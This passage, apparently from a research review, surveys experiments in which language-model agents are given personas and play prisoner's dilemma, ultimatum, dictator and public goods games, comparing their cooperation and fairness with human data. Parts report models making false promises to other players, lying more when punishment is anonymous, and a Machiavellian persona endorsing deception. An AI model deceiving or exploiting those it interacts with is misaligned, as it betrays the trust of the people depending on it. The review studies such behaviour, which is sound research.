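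A one-line cooperative persona can even reduce cooperation. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) told agents either "You are cooperative." or "You are selfish." The prompt described a criminal interrogation in which two neutrally labeled options led to penalties. When at least one penalty was larger than 1, the cooperative line raised cooperation by about 21 points in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 22 in Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. It made no clear difference in GPT-5.4 Nano, and it lowered cooperation by 30 points in Grok 4.20 and 68 in Qwen3 235B. When the researchers shrank all the penalties in proportion until none exceeded 1, the cooperative line lowered cooperation in all five models.

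The experiment does not establish why. The word "cooperative" may be ambiguous, since a cooperative suspect in an interrogation helps the police, which means betraying the partner. This would explain a reversal in Qwen3 and Grok, but not why the size of the penalties reverses the effect in Claude and Gemini. Neutral labels alone don't cause the problem, because Phelps and Russell also used them and found the expected order. However, their descriptions were longer and made clear whose interests the character cared about.

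### The effects of other traits

In the human meta-analysis, extraversion, conscientiousness and neuroticism had almost no effect on prosocial behavior. Sakai's results are fairly close to this pattern, since agreeableness had a larger effect than any other trait in all three models. In *NetworkGames*, the difference in cooperation between thinking and feeling types was by far the largest. Introverted types cooperated only about 6 points more than extraverted ones, and the other two Myers-Briggs preferences had no significant effect.

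Ong's results match Proto's less closely. Steering toward conscientiousness reduced troublemaking and lying and improved pairs' joint results, much as agreeableness did. But conscientious participants in Proto's repeated games cooperated less.

The two methods may have assigned different versions of conscientiousness. Sakai's prompt describes a conscientious agent as organized, disciplined and systematic, which has little to do with how it treats a partner. Ong's steering direction can include anything the model associates with the trait's name, such as taking obligations to others seriously. In a sample response, the conscientious agent kept to its announced move and argued that constant cooperation is better in the long run even if the partner always defects. That is false in this game, because an agent that cooperates with a defector gets five years in prison instead of three.

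Ong's method may also have made the model nicer in general. Steering toward openness, conscientiousness or agreeableness reduced the median troublemaking rate to zero, and people like to see all three traits in themselves. If the directions for these traits overlap, adding any one of them partly adds the others. Researchers could test this by measuring the angles between the directions, or by steering toward an attractive trait that has nothing to do with other people, such as a love of music.

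The evidence on neuroticism is less clear. The trait correlated at −.23 with cooperation among Hishiki's agents, but at about zero in the human meta-analysis. Some individual human experiments do fit the agents' result. Leon and colleagues cite one by Lönnqvist and colleagues (2011), in which less neurotic people cooperated more in a prisoner's dilemma, but only when they played for real payoffs. Attitudes to risk explained that effect, and Hishiki and colleagues similarly interpret their agents' behavior as an attempt to avoid losses.

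### Other games and repeated matches

Sakai and Ong studied only the prisoner's dilemma, so their experiments can't show whether personas have strong and weak effects on agents in the same games where traits have strong and weak effects on people. Phelps and Russell also had their agents play the dictator game, where the altruistic and selfish groups differed by 39 points on a scale from 0 to 100, compared with 26 in the prisoner's dilemma. In people, considerate traits also predict behavior somewhat better in the dictator game than in social dilemmas. The match is modest because the agents never played the responder in the ultimatum game, a role in which honesty-humility has almost no effect.

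In people, the effect of agreeableness fades over dozens of matches, but Sakai's agents had no memory of earlier matches, so they could learn only during the ten rounds of each match. The disagreeable GPT-4o and GPT-5 agents did not change how they played over those rounds.

Selfishness alone doesn't explain such behavior. Against tit for tat, constant defection earns 14 points, while cooperating for nine rounds and then defecting earns 32. An agent that cared only about points would have good reason to cooperate at least once, because it can't otherwise find out whether its partner will reciprocate. Proto's disagreeable participants cooperated 55% of the time, and did so more often as they gained experience. An agent with an agreeableness of 1 is therefore a poor model of a disagreeable person, who can still learn to cooperate for profit.

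## Honest and selfish personas: fair offers, punishment and kept promises

Most of the agents described so far had Big Five personas, which don't include honesty-humility, the broad trait that best predicts whether people cooperate. The best evidence on agents comes from the opposite end of that trait, where researchers assigned selfish personas based on the dark factor.

### Three kinds of honesty

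An "honest" agent could be one that tells the truth, one that keeps its promises, or one high in honesty-humility. Telling the truth concerns facts, such as whether a used car has a defect. Keeping a promise concerns one's own later actions, and a broken promise isn't always a lie, because a player may sincerely promise to cooperate and later change their mind. Honesty-humility is mostly about not exploiting people, and a player can exploit someone without saying anything, for example by keeping all the money in a dictator game.

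A persona can change one kind of honesty without changing others. In *Exploitation Without Deception*, steering a model toward dark traits made its answers more exploitative but no more deceptive. A prompt describing the model as Machiavellian had a broader effect, raising its average over 12 scenarios from 1.38 to 4.83 on a five-point scale of dark behavior. The model could average that high only by also endorsing the deceptions in the two scenarios about lying. Yet the prompt changed none of its six answers in a separate task, where the model knew the payoffs of two options and advised a trusting partner. Six yes-or-no answers are a coarse measure, but they are a reason not to assume that an agent with a dishonest persona will lie whenever it can.

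### Agents with honesty-humility

Few researchers have assigned HEXACO traits to agents, and fewer still have had those agents play economic games. The clearest example is *Interpolative Decoding*, in which Yeh, Cadigan and colleagues (2025) wrote a pair of opposite descriptions for each of three HEXACO traits: honesty-humility, agreeableness and emotionality (roughly, anxiety and attachment to others). The agent then decided how much of $100 to give to a coworker, as in the dictator game.

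To set the strength of a trait, they ran the model with both descriptions and combined its scores for each possible next word:

score = *A* + λ(*A* − *B*)

*A* is the score under the high description, *B* is the score under the low one, and λ is a number the researchers choose. At λ = 0 the formula gives the high description's score, and at λ = −1 it gives the low one's. Values of λ outside that range exaggerate the difference between the two.

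The amount given correlated with λ at .74 for honesty-humility, .49 for agreeableness and −.03 for emotionality. The correlations for people playing the dictator game fall in the same order but are much lower. The sizes aren't comparable, because Yeh and colleagues varied λ from −30 to 30 in steps of 10, which made six of their seven settings far more extreme than either description. The matching order is also weak evidence, since three traits can be ordered in only six ways.

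The dictator game is an easy test for a persona high in honesty-humility. The persona's prompt includes the statement that the agent never takes advantage of others, which nearly determines how it will divide the money. The responder's role in the ultimatum game would be a harder test, since the trait has little effect on how people play that role.

It is also uncertain whether agents differ in honesty-humility unless someone makes them. *Applying Psychometrics to Large Language Model Simulated Populations* (2025) used agents to repeat the kind of study that produced the HEXACO model. Honesty-humility did not emerge as a trait in the less diverse of two agent populations.

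### Fair and selfish offers

The closest comparison between models and people uses the dark factor (D). In *When Artificial Minds Negotiate*, Ferraz, Olah and colleagues (2025) had 17 open models play one round of the ultimatum game over €40. Proposers chose between an even split and one that gave them €32 and the responder €8. Responders accepted or rejected the €8 offer.

The persona prompt defined D, assigned the agent a level from 1 to 5 and described that level. An agent at level 1 rarely harms others and puts fairness before personal gain. An agent at level 5 ruthlessly pursues its own interests and may enjoy other people's suffering. The models made more than 400,000 decisions, including those made without a persona. The table gives results from the journal version, *When artificial minds negotiate* (2026), for agents with personas, averaged over all 17 models.

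| Level of D | Proposers who offered an even split | Responders who accepted €8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91% | 69% |
| 2 | 77% | 78% |
| 3 | 42% | 92% |
| 4 | 18% | 86% |
| 5 | 17% | 75% |

The human data come from Hilbig and Thielmann (2025), who gave 4,166 people a questionnaire on D and then one of the same two choices. Ferraz and colleagues divided these people into five groups by score. Fair offers fell by 56 percentage points, from 90% in the lowest group to 34% in the highest. In the models they fell by 75 points, so the persona's effect was about a third larger than the human one. This match is much closer than in Sakai and colleagues' experiment, where agreeableness had about five times the expected effect.

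The odds ratios make the difference look larger. For each standard deviation increase in D, the odds of a fair offer fell by 78% in models (odds ratio 0.216) and 49% in people (0.51). But a standard deviation probably covers more of the scale among agents than among people. Ferraz and colleagues assigned equal numbers of agents to each level, which makes one standard deviation about 1.4 levels, while most people had low scores. From the lowest level to the highest, the odds of a fair offer fell by a factor of about 51 in models and 17 in people.

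The smooth decline in the models' fairness comes partly from averaging. At the two highest levels, 12 of the 17 models chose the selfish split more than 99% of the time. In a smaller check, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.1 always made fair offers at levels 1 and 2 and never at levels 3 to 5. A single model may therefore change abruptly from fair to unfair offers, and averaging models that change at different levels produces a gradual curve. All 17 models became less fair as D rose, although the correlation for one was only −.04.

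This is good evidence that a selfish persona makes proposers less fair, but the prompt nearly dictates the choice. At level 1, the prompt instructs the agent to prioritize fairness and then lists an even split as one of two options. The description contains much less about how a responder should treat an unfair offer, so the responder role is a better test of whether the persona affects behavior as the human trait does.

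### How selfish people answer an unfair offer

Ferraz and colleagues contradict themselves about what people did in this role. In the introduction to the 2025 version, they write that people high in D were more willing to accept the €8, but in the abstract, that such people became more punitive. The journal version also contains both claims.

People high in D rejected the unfair offer more often. Hilbig and Thielmann counted acceptance as the prosocial choice and found an odds ratio of 0.40, meaning that the odds of accepting fell by 60% with each standard deviation increase in D. Overall, 81% of people accepted, and from that rate, someone one standard deviation higher in D would accept about 63% of the time. Acceptance was 76 percentage points lower in the highest of the five groups than in the lowest.

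D includes a willingness to harm others as well as greed, which may explain why selfish people turn down money. Hilbig and Thielmann also used a game in which responders could reduce the proposer's payoff at no cost to themselves, and people high in D did so more often. In the ultimatum game, their spite apparently outweighed the greed that would have led them to accept.

People high in D may have rejected offers because the €8 was imaginary and rejecting it cost them nothing. Thielmann and colleagues' meta-analysis, which includes games for real money, found correlations of about zero between dark traits and responders' choices. People high in D might well accept more often if they could keep the money. The hypothetical game is still the fairer comparison for agents.

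The models showed no such decline. Across all 17 models pooled, each standard deviation increase in D multiplied the odds of accepting by 1.20, a slight change in the opposite direction from people. Five models accepted every offer at every level. The persona still had some effect, since average acceptance rose 23 points from level 1 to level 3 and then fell 16 points by level 5.

A plausible explanation is that the prompt gives responders conflicting reasons. An agent told to value fairness may reject an unfair split because it is unfair, whereas people low in D mostly accept it. At level 5, self-interest is a reason to take the money, but pleasure in others' suffering is a reason to refuse it. Ferraz and colleagues suggest instead that safety training may make models resist the most selfish personas. Neither explanation has been tested directly yet.

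Their main explanation is that responders are in a stronger situation than proposers, since comparing €8 with nothing leaves little room for personality to affect the decision. But the human data count against this, because people faced the same choices and D predicted their behavior more strongly when they were responders (odds ratio 0.40) than when they were proposers (0.51).

Results from a second set of prompts fit better with the idea that the original wording was ambiguous. For five of the models, Ferraz and colleagues wrote prompts that spelled out what each level implied for the choice. Prompts told level 1 responders that they felt compelled to answer unfair treatment even at a cost, and level 5 responders that rejecting money was irrational. The correlation between D and acceptance rose from −.29 to +.46, so the agents followed their personas when the prompt made clear which choice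 the persona implied.

The new prompts, however, told selfish agents to accept and fair ones to punish, the reverse of what people did. The human correlation is −.31, almost exactly what these five models had shown with the original prompts. Ferraz and colleagues present the change as making the models more sensitive to personality but their acceptance rates less human-like. It also reversed a relationship that had been about right. Some models therefore do have a human-like gradient as responders, even though the average of all 17 does not.

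### Reasons that change more than choices

Ferraz and colleagues also asked each agent to justify its decision in a sentence or two. As D rose from 1 to 5, the share of justifications containing the word "fairness" fell from 89% to 9%, and the share containing "gain" rose from 30% to 73%. Responders' language shifted similarly, though their acceptance rates followed no steady trend. Across the five levels, self-interested language had a correlation of .89 with selfish offers among proposers, but only .37 with acceptance among responders.

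Ferraz and colleagues conclude that the prompt changes the models' reasoning, but that something then blocks the effect on behavior. The design can't establish this, because the agents gave their decision before their justification, which may only be an in-character defense of a choice already made. Either way, a responder that talks like a ruthless negotiator may accept a poor offer about as readily as one that talks about cooperation.

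### Why the pooled averages mislead

Averaged over all levels of D, 49% of the models' offers were fair, compared with 81% of people's. Ferraz and colleagues take this as a sign that models are more selfish proposers by default, but the average depends on how many players are at each level. Each of the two most selfish personas was given to one agent in five, whereas few people score that high on D.

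If people's fair offers declined evenly from 90% to 34% across the levels, an average of 81% would mean the typical person was between the first and second levels. A sample with equal numbers of people at every level would make fair offers about 62% of the time. That would reduce the gap between models and people from 32 points to 13, and at level 1 there is no gap.

For responders, pooling has the opposite effect and makes models and people look alike when they differ. Models accepted 80% of unfair offers and people accepted 81%, a difference well within chance. But acceptance among people fell by 76 points from the least selfish group to the most selfish, so the most selfish group can't have accepted more than 24%. If acceptance declined evenly and the groups were equal in size, people would accept at most 62% of offers overall. The averages nearly match because the human sample had few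 selfish people and the models mostly accepted unfair offers whatever their persona.

Any estimate of the models' default fairness would have to come from the agents without a persona, which received only the description of the game and an instruction not to play a role. Even those agents should be compared with ordinary people rather than with a sample spread evenly over D.

### Punishing unfairness in other experiments

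Despite the high acceptance rates, language models do punish unfairness in some settings. In *Outraged AI* (2025), models could pay to punish people who had divided a sum unevenly, and all four tested models punished more often than people did. The odds of punishing were about 12 times as high for o3-mini as for people, and about 45 times as high for DeepSeek-R1. People punished more as the split became more unequal and less as punishment became more expensive. The models' punishment rose sharply when the split went from 15:15 to 16:14 and then stayed about the same, and cost affected them less than it affected people.

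The agent's role may explain part of the contrast with Ferraz and colleagues' responders, since a responder who rejects an offer leaves both players with nothing. In *Investigating Prosocial Behavior Theory in LLM Agents under Policy-Induced Inequities* (2025), the agent was an outsider who judged how one player had divided $30 with another. It could accept the division and receive $10, or give up part of the $10 to wipe out the first player's earnings without reducing the second's. DeepSeek-v3 often punished unequal splits and Qwen-2.5 rarely did, so the role can't be the whole explanation. These agents had no assigned traits like those Ferraz and colleagues used, and the differences between them come from the models themselves.

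A more detailed persona may also make responders more human-like. *Bias-Adjusted LLM Agents for Human-Like Decision-Making via Behavioral Economics* (2025) describes agents by 21 measures from behavioral economics instead of one broad trait. These personas brought the results of a one-shot ultimatum game closer to human results, especially for responders, whereas Ferraz and colleagues found the better match among proposers. This difference supports the view that a general description of selfishness gives a responder too little information, although the two studies used different models and prompts.

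In the trust game, the second player can keep the money without any risk of a veto. As expected, the models in *Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning* (2025) all returned much less than people did when they played this role with a selfish persona. They were less consistent as selfish first players. Google's Bard still sent about half of its money, roughly as much as people did. This can be consistent with the persona, since a selfish player who expects a good return should also send money. However, the people were not told to be selfish, so the results don't show how a selfish person would have played.

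### Promises between agents

Whether agents keep their promises is a separate question from whether they exploit others, and most of the evidence comes from models without personas. *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (Seyedin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) tested five agents in a 20-round public goods game. Each agent received 20 tokens per round and got back 0.32 tokens for every token anyone contributed. In some versions, the agents could send messages before contributing, or one agent was a manager who could punish the others.

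Qwen Plus contributed nothing when it could not send messages and could not be punished. With both public and private messages, it contributed in 62% of rounds, but 20% of its messages about what it would contribute were false. Under a manager with the power to punish, it contributed in 56% to 76% of rounds, depending on how the manager got the job, but 13% to 33% of its promises were still false.

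Seyedin and colleagues contrast it with Grok 3, which they call an honest defector. Without messages or a manager, Grok contributed in only 16% of rounds, and its deception rate was 0.9%. The label is doubtful, because Grok contributed in 95% of rounds once it could talk to the others, which left it little opportunity to break its word. The low rates of lying among Ong and colleagues' agreeable agents are weak evidence of honesty for the same reason.

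Anonymity can also affect how honest an agent is. When the manager's punishments became anonymous, most of the models made more false promises. Even GPT-4o's rate rose, from 0% to 2.4%. Only DeepSeek V3 remained as honest as before.

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report a much higher figure in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, where nine models departed from a publicly announced move in 56.6% of cases. But the researchers chose the announcement before the model decided what to do in a one-shot game, so a model that ignored it wasn't breaking a promise in the usual sense.

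Models could depart from their announcements this often simply by ignoring them. Shi and colleagues tested every possible announcement in six games, three with two possible moves and three with six. A model that ignored the announcement and always made the same move would depart from it in half of the cases in the two-move games and five sixths in the six-move games. Some departures also hurt nobody, such as volunteering for a task when no one else has offered. Most of the models' written reasoning showed no awareness of breaking a promise, which also suggests indifference more than deliberate deception.

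None of these experiments assigned an honest persona, so they don't show whether one would make an agent keep its promises. A good test would let agents make their own promises and then give them a reason to break those promises.

### People's promises to agents

An agent's persona can also affect whether people keep their promises to it. In *Words or Deeds?*, each of the 42 students played against all five agents. The table shows how often each agent cooperated and how often people cooperated with it.

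| Agent's main trait | Agent cooperated | People cooperated |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | 89.3% | 72.2% |
| Conscientiousness | 81.3% | 64.6% (average with openness) |
| Openness | 78.2% | 64.6% (average with conscientiousness) |
| Extraversion | 72.2% | 56.0% |
| Neuroticism | 67.5% | 65.1% |

The agreeable agent cooperated most, 22 points more than the neurotic one. The agents were responding to how people treated them, so these rates don't measure the personas alone. Because every persona was at the high end of its trait, the experiment can't show how a disagreeable agent would have fared with people.

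People kept 82.4% of the promises they made to the agreeable agent and 68.1% of those they made to the extraverted one. The rates did not differ significantly between any other pair of agents. This result adds little beyond the difference in cooperation rates, because people said they would cooperate in 96% of their statements, so keeping a promise usually meant cooperating.

People often used promises strategically. Close to half of all defections came directly after the person had promised to cooperate. Cooperation fell from 82% in the first round to 42% in the last. People cooperated about 3 points more with an agent for each standard deviation they scored higher on its main trait. Their own trait scores made no detectable difference to how often they kept their promises.

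Language models are poor judges of such promises because they usually predict that people will keep them. The researchers had eight other models, which did not play, predict each person's next move from the earlier moves. When the models could also read the conversation before the move, accuracy rose from 76% to 95% for promises people kept but fell from 65% to 17% for promises people broke.

The error was clearest when people announced a move they hadn't yet made in that game. The models predicted that these people would keep their word 69% of the time, but they did so 40% of the time. When the models were given a list of what the person had promised and done in earlier rounds, their prediction fell to 40%. An agent that trusts promises this readily would be easy to exploit, whatever its persona, but a simple record of kept and broken promises might protect it.

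Being generous to people doesn't guarantee their cooperation either. People tend to cooperate less with machines than with each other, which researchers call the machine penalty. *Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents* (2024) reports that agents based on language models can overcome it. In the 2026 journal version, Wang, Song and colleagues specify that fair agents did so, while selfish and altruistic ones did not. The altruistic agents' result fits poorly with the success of the agreeable agent in *Words or Deeds?*, but that agent still defected in about one round in ten, and the study compared it only with other agents, not with a human partner.

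## How much depends on the underlying model

The same persona can have opposite effects in two models. The line "You are cooperative." made some of the models Han and colleagues tested cooperate more and others less. Models can also differ when a persona works in the expected direction. Sakai's most agreeable GPT-4o agents were easier to exploit than GPT-5 agents with the same agreeableness score. We need to know how a model plays without a persona before we can judge what the persona does.

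### Default cooperation rates

The rate at which a model cooperates without a persona limits how much a persona can raise or lower it. If a model cooperates 95% of the time without one, a kind persona can raise that rate by at most 5 percentage points, while a selfish persona can lower it by up to 95.

Companies train chat models to give replies that people find helpful and considerate, so a model without a persona may already act somewhat like an agreeable person. Some default cooperation rates fit this idea. In Li and Shirado's *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025), each model played a single-round prisoner's dilemma 100 times. GPT-4o cooperated 95 times, Gemini 2.0 Flash 96 times and Claude 3.7 Sonnet every time, which left little room for an agreeable persona to raise the rate. But DeepSeek-V3, also a chat model, cooperated only three times, so helpfulness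 training doesn't guarantee a cooperative default.

Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, measured how often 25 models cooperated by default in the prisoner's dilemma and other social dilemmas, with the moves labeled by letters. Cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Newer models were not consistently more or less cooperative. Among OpenAI's small models, the rate fell from 50% in GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% in GPT-5 Nano, while in Google's Flash models it rose from 8% in version 2.0 to 57% in version 3.

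Affonso attributes these differences mainly to how each company trains its models. That is plausible, but the models did not all face the same opponents. The nine leading models played only fixed programs, while the 16 others, mostly cheaper, also played one another. A model that reciprocates will cooperate less if more of its opponents defect, so some of the gap between large and small models may come from the difference in opponents.

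Default rates also vary widely between studies. Gemini 2.0 Flash cooperated 96% of the time in Li and Shirado's single round and 8% in Affonso's games. Llama 3.3 70B cooperated in every round of the prisoner's dilemma in *The Memory Curse* (2026), which varied how much of the history models could see. In Affonso's games it cooperated only 14% of the time after a partner cooperated and, oddly, 22% after a partner defected. A default rate therefore describes a model in a particular game with a particular prompt.

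A prompt without an assigned persona isn't necessarily neutral either. The prompt in *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) describes each model as a human decision-maker with limited ability to compute optimal strategies. This is a light persona, and it could easily change how a model plays.

### Twenty characters in four small models

Leon and colleagues tested a wider range of characters than most researchers. They gave their 20 Portuguese life stories to four small open models: Ministral 3 with 3 billion parameters, Phi-4 with 14 billion, Gemma 3 with 12 billion, and the small "e4b" version of Gemma 4. The agents played split or steal, with the same payoffs as Sakai's prisoner's dilemma. In each round, the agent and its partner exchanged a few sentences in European Portuguese, then chose at the same time to split or steal.

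Each character played one session of 15 rounds in each model at each of two temperature settings, which control how much a model's replies vary. That makes 160 sessions and 2,400 rounds. Both players split in about 74% of rounds, both stole in about 15%, and one stole while the other split in fewer than 11%.

Phi-4 and Ministral chose to split in every round of most sessions. The personas include a car salesman who always thinks of his own financial gain, an unemployed man in debt and a student who does whatever benefits him without remorse, so many of the selfish characters must have cooperated throughout. The two Gemma models varied more. Depending on the temperature, Gemma 3's play sometimes resembled tit for tat, sometimes grim trigger and sometimes unconditional cooperation.

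*The Memory Curse* also tested Gemma 3 12B, without a persona, and it cooperated in nearly 100% of rounds. It cooperated less in Leon's experiment. The life stories could explain the difference, but so could the conversation, the language or the partner, which also differed. Leon and colleagues ran no sessions without a persona, so they can't isolate the effect of the stories.

To compare characters, Claude Opus 4.6 rated each story on the Big Five personality traits, and the stories were then sorted into five groups. Agreeable ("prosocial") and conscientious ("principled") characters cooperated most consistently. "Self-interested" and "analytical" characters exploited their partners most, and the analytical group had the lowest share of rounds in which both players split.

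The analytical result is weak because the group has only two members, with 16 sessions between them. Rita is emotionally detached and analyzes before she acts, while André likes to gamble and prefers a large win to a safe one. They are grouped together because both are high in openness, which in people goes with slightly more cooperation. Their stories suggest they steal for other reasons, Rita out of calculation and André out of a taste for risk. The sorting is also debatable for the principled group, which includes Marta, who trains to win and always wants to be ahead.

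The partner, GPT-4.1 mini, is a more serious problem. Its prompt specified natural dialogue of 30 to 45 words but gave no instructions on how to play. It must have split in at least 74% of rounds, although the same model cooperated only 38.5% of the time in Affonso's games. Perhaps friendly conversation made it more cooperative. Ministral agents also often announced their decision at the end of their turn, so the partner could read it before choosing.

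Because the partner rarely stole from an agent that split, the experiment shows little about how easily agents can be exploited. Leon and colleagues recommend that future experiments give the partner fixed policies, including a competitive one.

### Comparing models with personas

Han and colleagues' experiment allows a more direct comparison, because all five models played the same game with the same two one-line personas. The next table gives each model's average cooperation over both personas, the lowest and highest averages across penalty sizes, and the effect of replacing "selfish" with "cooperative" in the persona. The last column leaves out versions of the game with very small penalties.

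| Model | Average | Range across penalty sizes | Effect of the cooperative persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 75.1% | 68–87% | +22 points |
| Grok 4.20 | 71.3% | 27–91% | −30 points |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 60.6% | 44–68% | +2 points |
| Qwen3 235B | 43.5% | 40–49% | −68 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 41.5% | 37–45% | +21 points |

The most and least cooperative models differed by about 34 points. Changing the persona had a smaller effect than this gap in Claude and Gemini, but an effect twice as large as the gap in Qwen3. The cooperative persona lowered cooperation by an average of 11 points across the five models, but this average isn't representative of any of them. The model determined whether the persona changed cooperation and in which direction, but where the persona had an effect, it was large.

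Han and colleagues also report that differences between models, and in how each model responds to different languages, account for most of the variation in cooperation. Their analysis averages across personas before measuring that variation, so it can't be used to tell whether the model matters more than the persona.

Longer persona descriptions may have more uniform effects across models. Ferraz's detailed selfish personas made offers less fair in all 17 models, though only barely in one. The line "You are cooperative." leaves each model to infer whom it should cooperate with.

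The layout of a persona prompt can matter as much as its content. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) wrote the same persona, a strategic player who wants to maximize points, as a paragraph, a bulleted list and a table. The agents then played ten rounds with Sakai's payoffs.

Against a partner that always cooperated, GPT-5.2 earned two points more per round with the table than with the paragraph. Defecting against such a partner earns 5 points and cooperating earns 3, so two points is the largest possible difference. The agent must therefore have defected in practically every round with the table and cooperated in practically every round with the paragraph. Changing agreeableness from 1 to 5 had about the same effect on Sakai's GPT-5 agents.

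Models also differ in how sensitive they are to the persona's format. When two copies of GPT-5.2 played each other, they cooperated 76 points less with the persona written as a list than as a paragraph. The gap was about 77 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and only 1 for DeepSeek-V3.2. With a sensitive model, a researcher who writes the kind persona as a paragraph and the selfish one as a table could mistake a huge formatting effect for a personality effect. Keeping the format constant avoids that mistake, but the result may still hold only for that format.

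### Payoffs and language

Multiplying every payoff in a game by the same positive number is like counting in cents instead of dollars. It doesn't change which move earns more or by what proportion, so in theory it shouldn't change how anyone plays. Han and colleagues multiplied their four penalties (0, 2, 6 and 10) by ten numbers from 0.01 to 1,000, and cooperation changed in all five models. The largest change was in Grok, which mostly defected when the penalties were very small and mostly cooperated when they were of ordinary size.

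People also respond to the size of the stakes, but usually modestly, and mostly when the sums are large relative to their income. The agents had no income and nothing to spend points on, and the largest changes came at the low end of the scale. Han and colleagues suggest several explanations, including that models may process decimals differently from whole numbers, but their experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

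The language of the prompt can determine whether a persona works. In *Can LLMs effectively provide game-theoretic-based scenarios for cybersecurity?*, Proverbio, Buscemi and colleagues (2025) paired "cooperative" and "selfish" agents for ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma in English, French, Arabic, Vietnamese and Chinese. Pairs of cooperative Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents received the lowest penalties in English and the highest in the other four languages. Pairs of selfish Mistral Large agents did better than pairs of cooperative ones, while Llama showed nearly the opposite pattern. GPT-4o and Llama played most consistently across languages.

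Proverbio and colleagues list Gemini 1.5 among their four models in the methods section but report results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead. Han and colleagues later used prompts from the same software and noticed that the Arabic and Chinese versions describe the outcomes as penalties but tell the agent to maximize its reward. An agent that took this literally might try to collect penalties. If the earlier prompts had the same flaw, it could explain the poor results in Arabic and Chinese, but not those in French and Vietnamese.

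Both studies also use the interrogation story, in which "cooperative" can mean helping the other suspect or helping the police. The translations may differ in how strongly they suggest helping the police, so the measured effect of language includes the effect of the particular translations. Leon and colleagues' results come only from Portuguese, and nobody has yet repeated their experiment in English.

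### The partner's behavior

In an early study, *Nicer Than Humans*, Fontana, Pierri and Aiello (2024) left out personas, arguing that personas push a model toward predetermined behavior and hide how it plays by default. They had Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 play 100 rounds against programs that cooperated at random with a fixed probability. Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 rarely retaliated as long as the program defected in less than 30% of rounds. Llama 3 mostly defected unless the program always cooperated.

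GPT-4 was less forgiving. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), it defected for the rest of the game after a single defection by the other player, as the grim trigger strategy does. The finding appears to come from experiments that Akata and colleagues published in 2025.

A model that cooperates often by default can still be hard to exploit. Claude Opus 4.6, the most cooperative model in Affonso's survey, cooperated 92.8% of the time after its partner had cooperated and 4.5% of the time after its partner had defected. At those rates, it would cooperate in about 84% of rounds with a partner that cooperates nine times out of ten, and in about 13% with one that cooperates once in ten.

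*Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (de Melo, Feng and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that the partner matters. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 played 20 rounds with one of two programs. The generous program always cooperated after its partner cooperated, and often did so even after its partner defected. The extortionate program cooperated just enough to keep its partner cooperating while earning more for itself.

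The three models cooperated in 57%, 52% and 54% of rounds. On average, they cooperated in 91% of rounds with the generous program and 18% with the extortionate one. The partner's strategy thus made a difference of 73 percentage points, and the choice of model a difference of about 4. Because the programs responded to the agents' moves, an early cooperative move could lead to more cooperation on both sides and widen the gap.

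De Melo and colleagues also told the models in advance whether the partner had a reputation for being cooperative or competitive. The cooperation rate was 62% with partners described as cooperative and 42% with those described as competitive. This description is much like a persona for the other player. Experiments that assign personas rarely tell an agent about its partner's character, although human negotiators often know something about what their counterparts are like.

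The models differed clearly in the last round, even though averages were near 55%. With the generous program, Claude always cooperated to the end, while GPT-5.2 always defected in the last round. Gemini always cooperated in that round if its partner had a good reputation, but in Affonso's games Gemini 3 Pro never cooperated in the tenth and final round. So even a model's last-round behavior may not carry over from one experiment to another.

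### Explicit reasoning

Li and Shirado tested whether models cooperate less when they reason before choosing. In a single-round public goods game, GPT-4o contributed in 96% of trials when it answered directly. When it reasoned first, the rate fell by about 60 percentage points with five or six steps and was 33% with 15 steps. They then compared pairs of models, or two versions of one model, in a single-round prisoner's dilemma.

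| Without explicit reasoning | Cooperated | With explicit reasoning | Cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95% | o1 | 16% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 96% | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3% | DeepSeek-R1 | 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, extended thinking | 96% |

Cooperation was far lower with reasoning in the OpenAI and Google models, but reasoning made little difference in the other two. GPT-4o and o1 also differ in training, so the first row doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning. The Claude comparison is better controlled because it uses the same model with thinking off and on. Cooperation was only four points lower with thinking on.

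Li and Shirado had groups of four play ten rounds of a public goods game, telling them only that future interactions were uncertain. Groups of o1 agents cooperated about 20% of the time and earned 740 points on average, while groups of GPT-4o agents earned 3,932. The low cooperation among o1 agents is more surprising here than in a one-round game, because better reasoning could lead a model to cooperate when the game is repeated, as it seems to have done among Proto's high-scoring participants.

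Newer reasoning models did much better with a cooperative partner, reaching 91% in de Melo and colleagues' experiment. They also cooperated every time in a game where cooperation was the better choice whatever the partner did. The older models, Claude 3.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, cooperated in only about 60% of rounds of that game. Some of their defections were therefore probably mistakes about the payoffs rather than signs of selfishness, which is a reason to be careful with persona results from models of that generation.

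This improvement may not come from reasoning during the game. The newer models also had different training data and methods, and they still outperformed the older ones when de Melo and colleagues reduced how much they could reason.

None of these experiments combined explicit reasoning with assigned personas, and Sakai's GPT-5 agents reasoned only minimally. Running the same personas with and without reasoning would show whether a kind agent keeps to its persona when it thinks for longer.

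### The age and size of the models

No published experiment appears to have assigned personas to the leading models of late 2026 and measured their cooperation. Of the newest studies, De Melo and colleagues' October 2026 paper assigned no personas and used models that were no longer the newest available, while Affonso planned to test personality prompts but did not run them at scale.

The persona experiments mostly used older or smaller models. None of Leon's agents had more than 14 billion parameters, and Ong's model had 12 billion. Three of Han's five models were the small, cheap versions that companies sell alongside their main ones. Sakai used GPT-5 and Ye used GPT-5.2, which are closer to the most capable models of their generation, but Ye varied the format of one strategic character and did not compare kind characters with selfish ones.

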